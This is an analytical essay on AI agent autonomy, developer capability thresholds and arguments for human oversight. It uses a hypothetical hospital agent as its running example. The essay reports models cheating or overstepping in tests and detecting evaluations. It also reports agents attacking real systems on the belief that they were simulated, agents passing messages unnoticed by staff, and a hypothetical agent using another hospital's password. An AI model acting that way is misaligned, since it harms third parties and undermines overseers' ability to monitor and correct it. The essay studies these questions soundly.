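GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models, and it cheated least of the 20 that Gray Swan tested. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most likely explanation for this clustering is that companies train their models differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which is another reason to doubt that capability determines the rate, although the two tests were too different to compare directly.

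Another possible explanation is that more capable models are better at noticing tests. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that when the institute tested an early version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

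A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of runs, and oversteps at rate $r_1$ when it is suspicious and $r_2$ when it isn't. The rate that testers see is

$$r = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2.$$

If $s$ were 0.96 and the model never overstepped while suspicious, an observed rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that it overstepped in about 78 per cent of the runs where it suspected nothing. The 96 per cent comes from a different test, and there is no particular reason to think the true figure is close to 78 per cent. But a low rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves unobserved if the model nearly always thinks it might be watched.

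Suspicion can also make models behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, agents kept attacking real systems partly because they had convinced themselves that their surroundings were simulated. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may do the opposite of one that believes nothing around it is real. So the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent could reflect real progress, better detection of tests, or both. Since the change is so large and Opus 5.5 improved to a similar level, training probably accounts for much of it.

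Cheating doesn't seem to begin at a particular level of ability either, at least among leading models. In a separate AISI study of hacking exercises from July 2026, every model tried to cheat unprompted. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cases misses some. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, since a better hacker does more damage with each attempt and is harder to catch.

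Longer tasks have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of overstepping in each hour of work. Over a 27-hour task, the chance that it oversteps at least once is $1 - 0.999^{27}$, or about 2.7 per cent. Over a 167-hour task, it is about 15 per cent. The agent's character is the same in both cases, but someone who counts failures per instruction would see more of them as tasks get longer.

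### Where developers draw their lines

Policy thresholds must be based on something measurable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The large AI companies instead test for particular abilities. Most of their thresholds concern help with biological weapons or hacking, where a person supplies the goal. The table lists the thresholds most relevant to self-directed AI, from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as rewritten in February 2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version).

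| Developer | What it measures | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Ability to understand its own situation and evade simple oversight | DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, then further measures once that stops being enough |
| Anthropic | How much AI speeds up AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress | A published account of the risks and safeguards, with no promise to pause alone |
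| OpenAI, High level | Help with improving AI | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Strong security, to stop others from stealing the model |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Help with improving AI | Fully automated AI research | No further development until suitable safeguards exist |

OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports tests for Critical abilities in biology and hacking, and for High ability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help, only as a subject for research. No level of it would therefore trigger required safeguards.

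None of these companies has a threshold for a system having its own goals. Google DeepMind comes closest, because it measures abilities that a system would need to pursue a hidden goal successfully. Focusing on abilities is sensible, since nobody has a reliable test for final goals and a system that cannot get around its overseers is much less dangerous whatever its goals are. But a company can comply fully with its framework and still not know whether its model has goals of its own.

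Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Naam writes that Anthropic expects AI to double the company's pace of progress soon. METR estimated the overall speed-up at a factor of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has already reached that threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has, because METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

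### The proposal to limit capability in steps

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more ambitious kind of policy threshold in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". AI companies would agree on a limit, stay below it until they could show that their safeguards were adequate, and then move to a higher one. This is a claim about what people should allow. Altman and Brockman think that AI systems could become capable of taking control, and want developers to stop before that happens.

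For a yardstick, they looked to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If $L$ is the total loss on a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}.$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. It also quotes a METR employee who considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation. Much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would not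 account for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and agreed that nobody should let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he pointed out that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his examples, which use an index of overall capability:

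| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o3 despite having a much lower loss. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

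Kaplan also objected that a company could change its loss by altering its mix of training text or the format of the test. He added that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research.

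His objection about reinforcement learning is especially strong if the danger is that AI systems acquire goals nobody chose. People who expect this worry mainly about reinforcement learning on long tasks, not text prediction. A limit on loss would restrict the safer stage of training but not the riskier one. But Pachocki envisaged other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests.

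### A step, a slope or an effect of training

The amount of work that agents can do from one instruction has increased quickly and fairly steadily, so this change seems gradual rather than a threshold. Agents left to themselves also seem to invent more goals as models improve, though the evidence is mostly one study of three models from a single company. How often agents overstep or cheat doesn't rise or fall with capability. It differs most between companies and between successive versions of a model, apparently because of training.

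There is no good evidence so far of a capability threshold. This is weak reassurance, because a system with a hidden goal might behave well until it had the chance to act on it, and because researchers couldn't distinguish a jump from a gradual rise with current measures of capability. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to why they act as they do.

It is hard to tell whether there is a threshold, mainly because developers usually change a model's size, text data and reinforcement learning together. To separate the effects, a developer could train models of several sizes, save copies of each after different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, and give all the copies the same tests. The tests would include runs without a task, runs where someone cancels the task halfway, and jobs where overstepping is useful.

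| If the cause is | Larger models with the same reinforcement learning | The same model with more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A tipping point in ability | Behave alike up to some size, then change sharply | Change only if the training takes their ability past that point |
| A gradual effect of ability | Change a little with each increase in size | Change in proportion to the ability they gain |
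| Training | Behave much alike | Get better or worse depending on what the training rewards |

Reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, so the developer should run a second version of the training with the same tasks but a penalty for overstepping. If the two models were equally capable but behaved very differently, capability couldn't explain the difference. The testers would also have to record how often each model identified a situation as a possible test, and compare the test results with logs from ordinary use.

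Only the developers have what the comparison requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access might be enough to run the comparison, although METR's experience with redactions suggests that publishing the results could be harder.

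## Reasons for keeping people in the loop

"AI systems must be given their tasks by people" can also be a rule that nobody should let AI systems get their tasks any other way. People give several reasons for such a rule, and different reasons support keeping different powers: setting an agent's goal, approving a step before the agent takes it, or stopping the agent. People can keep some of these powers and give up others. For example, a programmer who leaves a coding agent in auto mode sets the goal and can stop the work, but approves almost none of the steps.

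Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to shorten the waiting list for surgery. The agent can edit the list, book operating theatres and write to patients. A lot could go wrong even if the agent's only goal is the one the manager typed.

### Catching mistakes in time

The argument from error assumes that agents sometimes misunderstand what people want, that some of the resulting harm is permanent, and that a person who reviews an agent's actions beforehand will catch some of the mistakes. Suppose two patients called Maria Lopez are waiting for the same operation, and an agent deletes one of them from the waiting list as a duplicate. By the time anyone finds out, her condition may be untreatable. A clerk who had to approve the deletion might have noticed that the dates of birth differed.

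In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the more control people give up to AI agents, the more risks they face. They were most concerned about risks to human life. They ranked agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to call, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

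Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, usually within limits that people set, so a ban on everything at the top of this scale would be hard to defend. Comparing the levels is more useful. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a 1980 incident in which American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. A clerk who sees only the agent's note, "duplicate record", has no second source to check it against.

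Approval also has a cost, so it isn't worth requiring for everything. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is a mistake, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose one action in a thousand is a mistake, the clerk catches 30 per cent of mistakes, and each review costs £5. If a wrongly booked theatre costs £200 to put right, reviewing a booking prevents an average loss of 6 pence. If a wrongful deletion does £1 million of harm, reviewing a deletion prevents an average loss of £300. The hospital should therefore ask the clerk to review deletions but not bookings.

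People who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, which would make $d$ very small. This is mainly a reason to ask less often, and a clerk who saw only the deletions would have few requests to read. A harder problem is that someone has to know in advance which steps are irreversible. A letter postponing an operation looks routine, but the patient who receives it might sell her car to pay for treatment abroad.

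### Keeping options open

The argument from uncertainty is that people should stay in the loop because nobody can yet confirm that AI systems will reliably behave as intended. The director of the UK's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister on November 29, 2026. According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), their letter said that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

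If nobody can tell whether a system has final goals of its own, people might supervise a harmless system for longer than necessary, or they might give up control of a system with bad goals and be unable to get it back. The first mistake wastes time and money, but it can be corrected later and does much less harm, so it seems sensible to keep control while the question is open.

How long to wait depends on when people expect to find out. Suppose that giving up control of a system would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year for ten years if its goals are good, and a single loss of 1,000 units if they are bad, and that the chance of bad goals is 0.5 per cent. Giving up control immediately is worth

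$$0.995 \times 10 - 0.005 \times 1000 = 4.95$$

units on average. If a reliable test will be available in two years, people could wait and then give up control only of a system that passes, which is worth $0.995 \times 8 = 7.96$. Waiting is better here even though giving up control immediately would have been a good bet. But if the test is six years away, waiting is worth only 3.98. The argument therefore justifies keeping control for now, while research continues, better than it justifies keeping control forever.

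Employers have more reason to trust a new employee than an AI system, even though they can't see into the employee's mind either. They have long experience of what people tend to want. One dishonest cashier doesn't mean the others are dishonest, but agents that run on the same model probably share any bad disposition it has.

People can also keep formal control of an AI system but lose the practical ability to stop it. If the hospital dismisses everyone who used to manage the list, then two years later it may be unable to stop the agent without cancelling surgery. To avoid this, it would have to pay for staff who can take over, and the comparison should include that cost.

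OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 version, a model should actively support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should flag evidence that it is misaligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed this new section but regretted that the new list of risks combines misaligned goals and execution errors, which the old version listed separately, into one category of failures originating with the model. The distinction matters because a model that makes mistakes will probably still stop when told to, while one with a hidden goal might not. The means of stopping a model therefore shouldn't depend on its agreement.

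### Someone to answer for the result

When Maria Lopez finds she is no longer on the list, she will want someone to explain what happened and put it right. According to the argument from responsibility, only people can be answerable in this way, and they can't reasonably answer for something they had no control over.

In an October 30 address to a meeting on AI at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Pope Leo XIV said that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". He also said that some decisions "must never be delegated", such as putting someone on a target list (a list of suspects, in the Italian text) or entering someone in a border-control database. The cognitive scientist Gary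 Marcus, who attended the meeting, reproduced the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

It is not completely clear what he was asking for. If a decision must never be delegated, a person has to make it. But he then said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", and a person who watches the system and can overrule it might provide that oversight.

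Someone who favours legal personhood for AI could propose that each system carry insurance, so that Maria Lopez would at least receive compensation. A company, which is also a legal person that people can sue, has directors who made decisions and owners who lose money when it pays. An insured AI system has neither, so the manager who put it in charge of the list could blame it and avoid responsibility.

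A person can also be responsible for an action without approving it. Dog owners are often liable for bites they didn't authorise, and a law could make hospitals liable for whatever their agents do. I think this is a sound objection to requiring a person to approve every step. The hospital still has a good reason to name someone who decides what the agent is for, hears complaints and can switch it off.

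Putting a person in the loop can make responsibility harder to trace. If the clerk has four seconds to approve each deletion, the hospital can blame the clerk for a mistake that nobody could have caught in that time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Pope's words "effective" and "informed" would rule this arrangement out. He also called for independent oversight and clear ways to challenge decisions and obtain remedies, and said that building institutions to provide these is perhaps the most urgent challenge.

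### Who should choose the goal

An agent could also follow the manager's instruction perfectly and still do something objectionable. Suppose a surgical team has 40 hours a week, enough for forty one-hour operations or ten four-hour ones. The fastest way to shorten the waiting list is to do all the short operations first, leaving people who need the long ones to wait, perhaps for years. A reviewer checking whether the agent had misunderstood the instruction would find nothing wrong. Someone has to decide whether the hospital should aim for the shortest list or the least suffering, and the patients have a better claim to a say in that decision than the software does.

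The argument from legitimacy is that choosing a goal means choosing whose interests come first, so the people who have to live with the result should have some influence over the choice. They have no such influence when a system picks its own goal.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a political version of this argument on November 30, 2026, in a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement with four "guardrails". The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a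 force for good.

A human in the loop is usually an employee or a customer, not a representative of everyone affected. Patients don't elect the hospital manager, and a company with perfect control over its agents could use them for purposes that most of the public opposes. Human control is therefore not enough to make a goal legitimate, but it does allow people to challenge the goal. Patients can complain to the manager, a regulator can overrule her, and voters can replace the government that funds the hospital. These remedies wouldn't work if the agent chose the goal and nobody could change it.

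OpenAI uses a related argument to explain why its models shouldn't try to improve the world on their own initiative. In *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It prefers a chain of command, in which models follow instructions that some people might disagree with. OpenAI still writes the rules at the top of that chain, so users can choose goals only within limits set by a private company.

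A system might someday predict what people would choose after careful thought. The October Model Spec gives the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the person might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its forecast as the person's decision. Similarly, a perfectly accurate opinion poll wouldn't make an election unnecessary, since elections exist partly to let voters choose.

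### Permission for a task and permission for a step

While looking for free operating theatres, the hospital's agent finds a password that opens another hospital's booking system. Using it would help shorten the list, as the manager asked. But she didn't ask the agent to use the password, and she couldn't have permitted it, because the other hospital's records aren't hers.

The argument from authority is that permission to pursue a goal covers only some ways of pursuing it. People can't foresee every method a capable agent will find, so they can't have agreed to all of them when they gave it the task. They also can't grant permissions they don't have. This second point is easy to miss when people talk about keeping a human in the loop. If the manager approves the use of the password, a human has approved the step, but one without the authority to do so.

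According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October revision organises the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these "the foundation of this approach". Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz notes a new rule that models shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. Under this rule, the hospital's agent couldn't ask a second agent to use the password.

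Another rule is that a model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The task looked that way to several of the agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all of an action's effects, because an attack on a real system is harmful whether or not it counts as a side effect. He is also unhappy that OpenAI has moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, which lets users override it.

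Someone could object that an agent's instructions leave out almost every step it takes. An agent that needed explicit permission for each step would be useless, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A model that reads instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. To avoid both problems, the Spec says a model should consider what the person would think if they knew the relevant facts, and check with them when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection.

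That works well when the answer is fairly clear. The manager would obviously accept a phone call to the theatre staff, and has no right to accept a break-in. Whether the agent may move a surgeon's day off is less clear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

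### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to select job applicants, assess credit and prioritise emergency patients, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. It would not normally apply to a coding agent.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

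- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Meeting the last requirement takes more than cutting the power. If someone stops an agent halfway through rewriting the surgery list, half the patients might be left on neither the old list nor the new one.

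Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. These four areas are among those that most concerned the Pope.

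The Act largely assumes that people set a system's goals, because it defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, but it has no separate rule requiring them to do so. Article 14 is meant to limit risks that arise when people use a system for that purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. An agent that adopted its own purpose would not fit this scheme well, though the requirement to detect anomalies and stop the system would still be useful.

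None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, the EU's Parliament and Council agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

### If systems never have goals of their own

Most of the reasons for human control would still apply even if AI systems never had final goals of their own. The agent that deletes Maria Lopez, favours short operations or uses a stolen password may only be pursuing the manager's goal, and patients would still need someone to answer for the result.

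The argument from uncertainty is different because it is about whether systems have goals of their own. Even if they have none, the reason for caution remains until people know this. De Zoete and Burnikell's warning also covers more than final goals, since a model can fail to act as its developers intend simply because it is sycophantic.

Two papers with similar titles raise different concerns. Mitchell and colleagues object to giving a model too much control over what a program does, even if the program begins with a user's request. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves its highest level of autonomy for systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. Someone who thinks AI systems could never develop their own objectives has little reason to worry about that level, but still has to answer Mitchell and colleagues' objection.

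### If the system is more reliable than its supervisor

Greater reliability does weaken the argument from error, though less quickly than one might expect. Suppose the clerk not only misses 70 per cent of the agent's mistakes but also wrongly blocks a fraction $f$ of its good actions, at a cost of $B$ each. Review is then worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f\,B + c.$$

If the clerk blocks one good deletion in twenty and each costs £200 to sort out, the right-hand side is about £15. When the agent makes one mistake in a thousand, review still saves £300. The clerk is far less reliable than the agent but is still worth having, because he or she sometimes notices what the agent missed. Review stops paying only when the agent makes fewer than about one mistake in 20,000, or when the clerk tends to miss the same mistakes that the agent makes.

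A good record is a weaker answer to the argument from uncertainty, because a hidden goal might not show up in the record. People would need other evidence of what the system was pursuing.

When an agent is more reliable than people, a hospital must choose between making fewer errors and having a person responsible for each decision. Suppose the agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, people get one in 100 wrong, and each error harms one patient. Over 10,000 decisions, people would harm 100 patients, compared with 10 for the agent. It would be hard to justify harming 90 more patients so that a person made each decision. The hospital would do better to let the agent decide and give a named person the power to hear appeals and stop the agent.

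Legitimacy and authority hardly depend on reliability. A skilled locksmith has no more right than a clumsy one to enter a stranger's house, and being good at shortening waiting lists doesn't entitle anyone to decide who should wait. OpenAI takes much the same position for its models. As Mowshowitz describes it, a model should warn people who are making a foolish choice, then let them make it.

| Argument | Power it mainly supports | If systems never have goals of their own | If the system is more reliable than its supervisor |
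|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Approving steps that can't be undone | Holds | Weakens, and fails once mistakes are rare enough |
| Uncertainty | Stopping and correcting the system | Holds until people know this | Holds while a good record is the only evidence |
| Responsibility | Setting the goal and stopping the system | Holds | Holds, but is a poor reason for approving each step |
| Legitimacy | Setting and changing the goal | Holds | Holds |
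| Authority | Approving steps beyond the permission given | Holds | Holds |

Only the risk of error and the limits of an agent's authority give much reason for people to approve individual steps, and they apply to different steps. The hospital agent has permission to delete a patient's entry, but a clerk should check the deletion because a mistake could be fatal. Looking at the other hospital's bookings might harm nobody, but the agent should ask someone at that hospital first because it lacks the authority.

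## How well human approval works, and the case for asking for less of it

The case for having people approve an agent's steps depends on their noticing when a step is wrong. Many people who build and use agents doubt that they will, because anyone who gets hundreds of requests a day tends to approve them out of habit. These critics want people to approve far fewer steps but still supervise agents by setting their goals and limits and dealing with the exceptions. The dispute is about what people should allow, but it depends heavily on how well people review what a machine proposes.

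### How often people approve

The best figures on human approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code's manual mode accepted 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97 per cent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, cites the earlier figure as a sign that human approval isn't working as a safety control. But an approval rate can't establish this by itself, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of them were harmless.

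In a more informative experiment, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

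The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Adding human approval to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so a mistake wouldn't have affected them, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because their work is riskier.

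Many users have stopped reviewing individual steps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder, new users run about 20 per cent of their sessions with full automatic approval, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the agent's request for approval lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see from it what the script will do.

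People approve plans much less readily. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They may often want a different design rather than have spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. An agent that asks once for approval of a plan may therefore get more scrutiny than one that asks about every command in it.

### Automation bias

People also defer to machines when they are supposed to form their own opinion. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and have since found it in medicine.

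*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

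| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong. The AI product was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using one that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

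*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

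However, people don't always defer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the other studies that tested experts this way had much weaker evidence of bias. This is a good reason not to apply the result from Anthropic's paid testers directly to engineers protecting their own company's database. But the radiologists were experts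 too, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

### Review that the law requires

Governments have often dealt with the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to check the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who was supposed to catch the algorithm's errors. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

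Green had already tested this kind of oversight with Yiling Chen in 2019. They gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who saw the score tended to anchor on it, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

European law still relies on human review, in Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight were designed for systems that give a person one output to consider, such as a risk score. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the important mistake could be in any of them.

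Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly criticize rules for listing what an overseer must be able to do while barely addressing whether anyone could do it at every decision. They want developers and employers to make oversight work rather than give up on it, and Margaret Mitchell also co-wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents. Their suggestions include planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks, and presenting related actions together.

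### The case for managing by exception

A person can't follow hundreds of agents at once. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) recounts that agents had already begun leaving one another messages on a shared software service in May. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service for a different reason, but the staff responsible hadn't understood how the agents were using them. The incident gives little support for leaving agents alone, but it also casts doubt on approving steps one at a time, because 700 reviewers with one agent each might all have missed that the agents were working together.

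Waiting for approval also slows work down. If an agent asks a question at eleven at night and its user answers at seven the next morning, it loses eight hours, even if the answer takes two seconds. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review than those who don't. Some of that difference may be because more productive engineers adopted auto mode sooner.

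Constant approval would also prevent agents from finding things that nobody thought to ask for. The island agents, for example, discovered that a block goes higher if thrown during a jump. A person who had to approve each throw would probably have seen no point in most of them.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) describes "management by exception", in which people mostly step in only when something goes wrong. Osmani doesn't recommend it for every task, and says people should decide how much freedom each task deserves and what checks would justify it. An agent that works towards a goal by itself also needs a measurable stopping condition, such as "load this page in under a second" rather than "improve the user experience".

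Some engineers already work like this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. But when the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent work, or check the result afterwards, depending on factors such as risk and available time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. These users may be changing how they supervise rather than supervising less.

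The main objection is that people who handle only exceptions may become bad at handling them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues think this also applies to AI agents, and suggest that people regularly do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills.

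They also warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, training could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This risk is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. It would affect any system that relies on human approval, though asking for fewer and more careful approvals should reduce it.

### An illustration with 10,000 actions

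A made-up example shows how checking less could catch more. A company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Two hundred of the actions are irreversible, and 9 of the 10 harmful ones are among those 200. One reviewer checks everything and spots 20 per cent of the harmful actions. Another checks only the 200 irreversible actions and spots 80 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, they catch

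$$10 \times 0.2 = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$$

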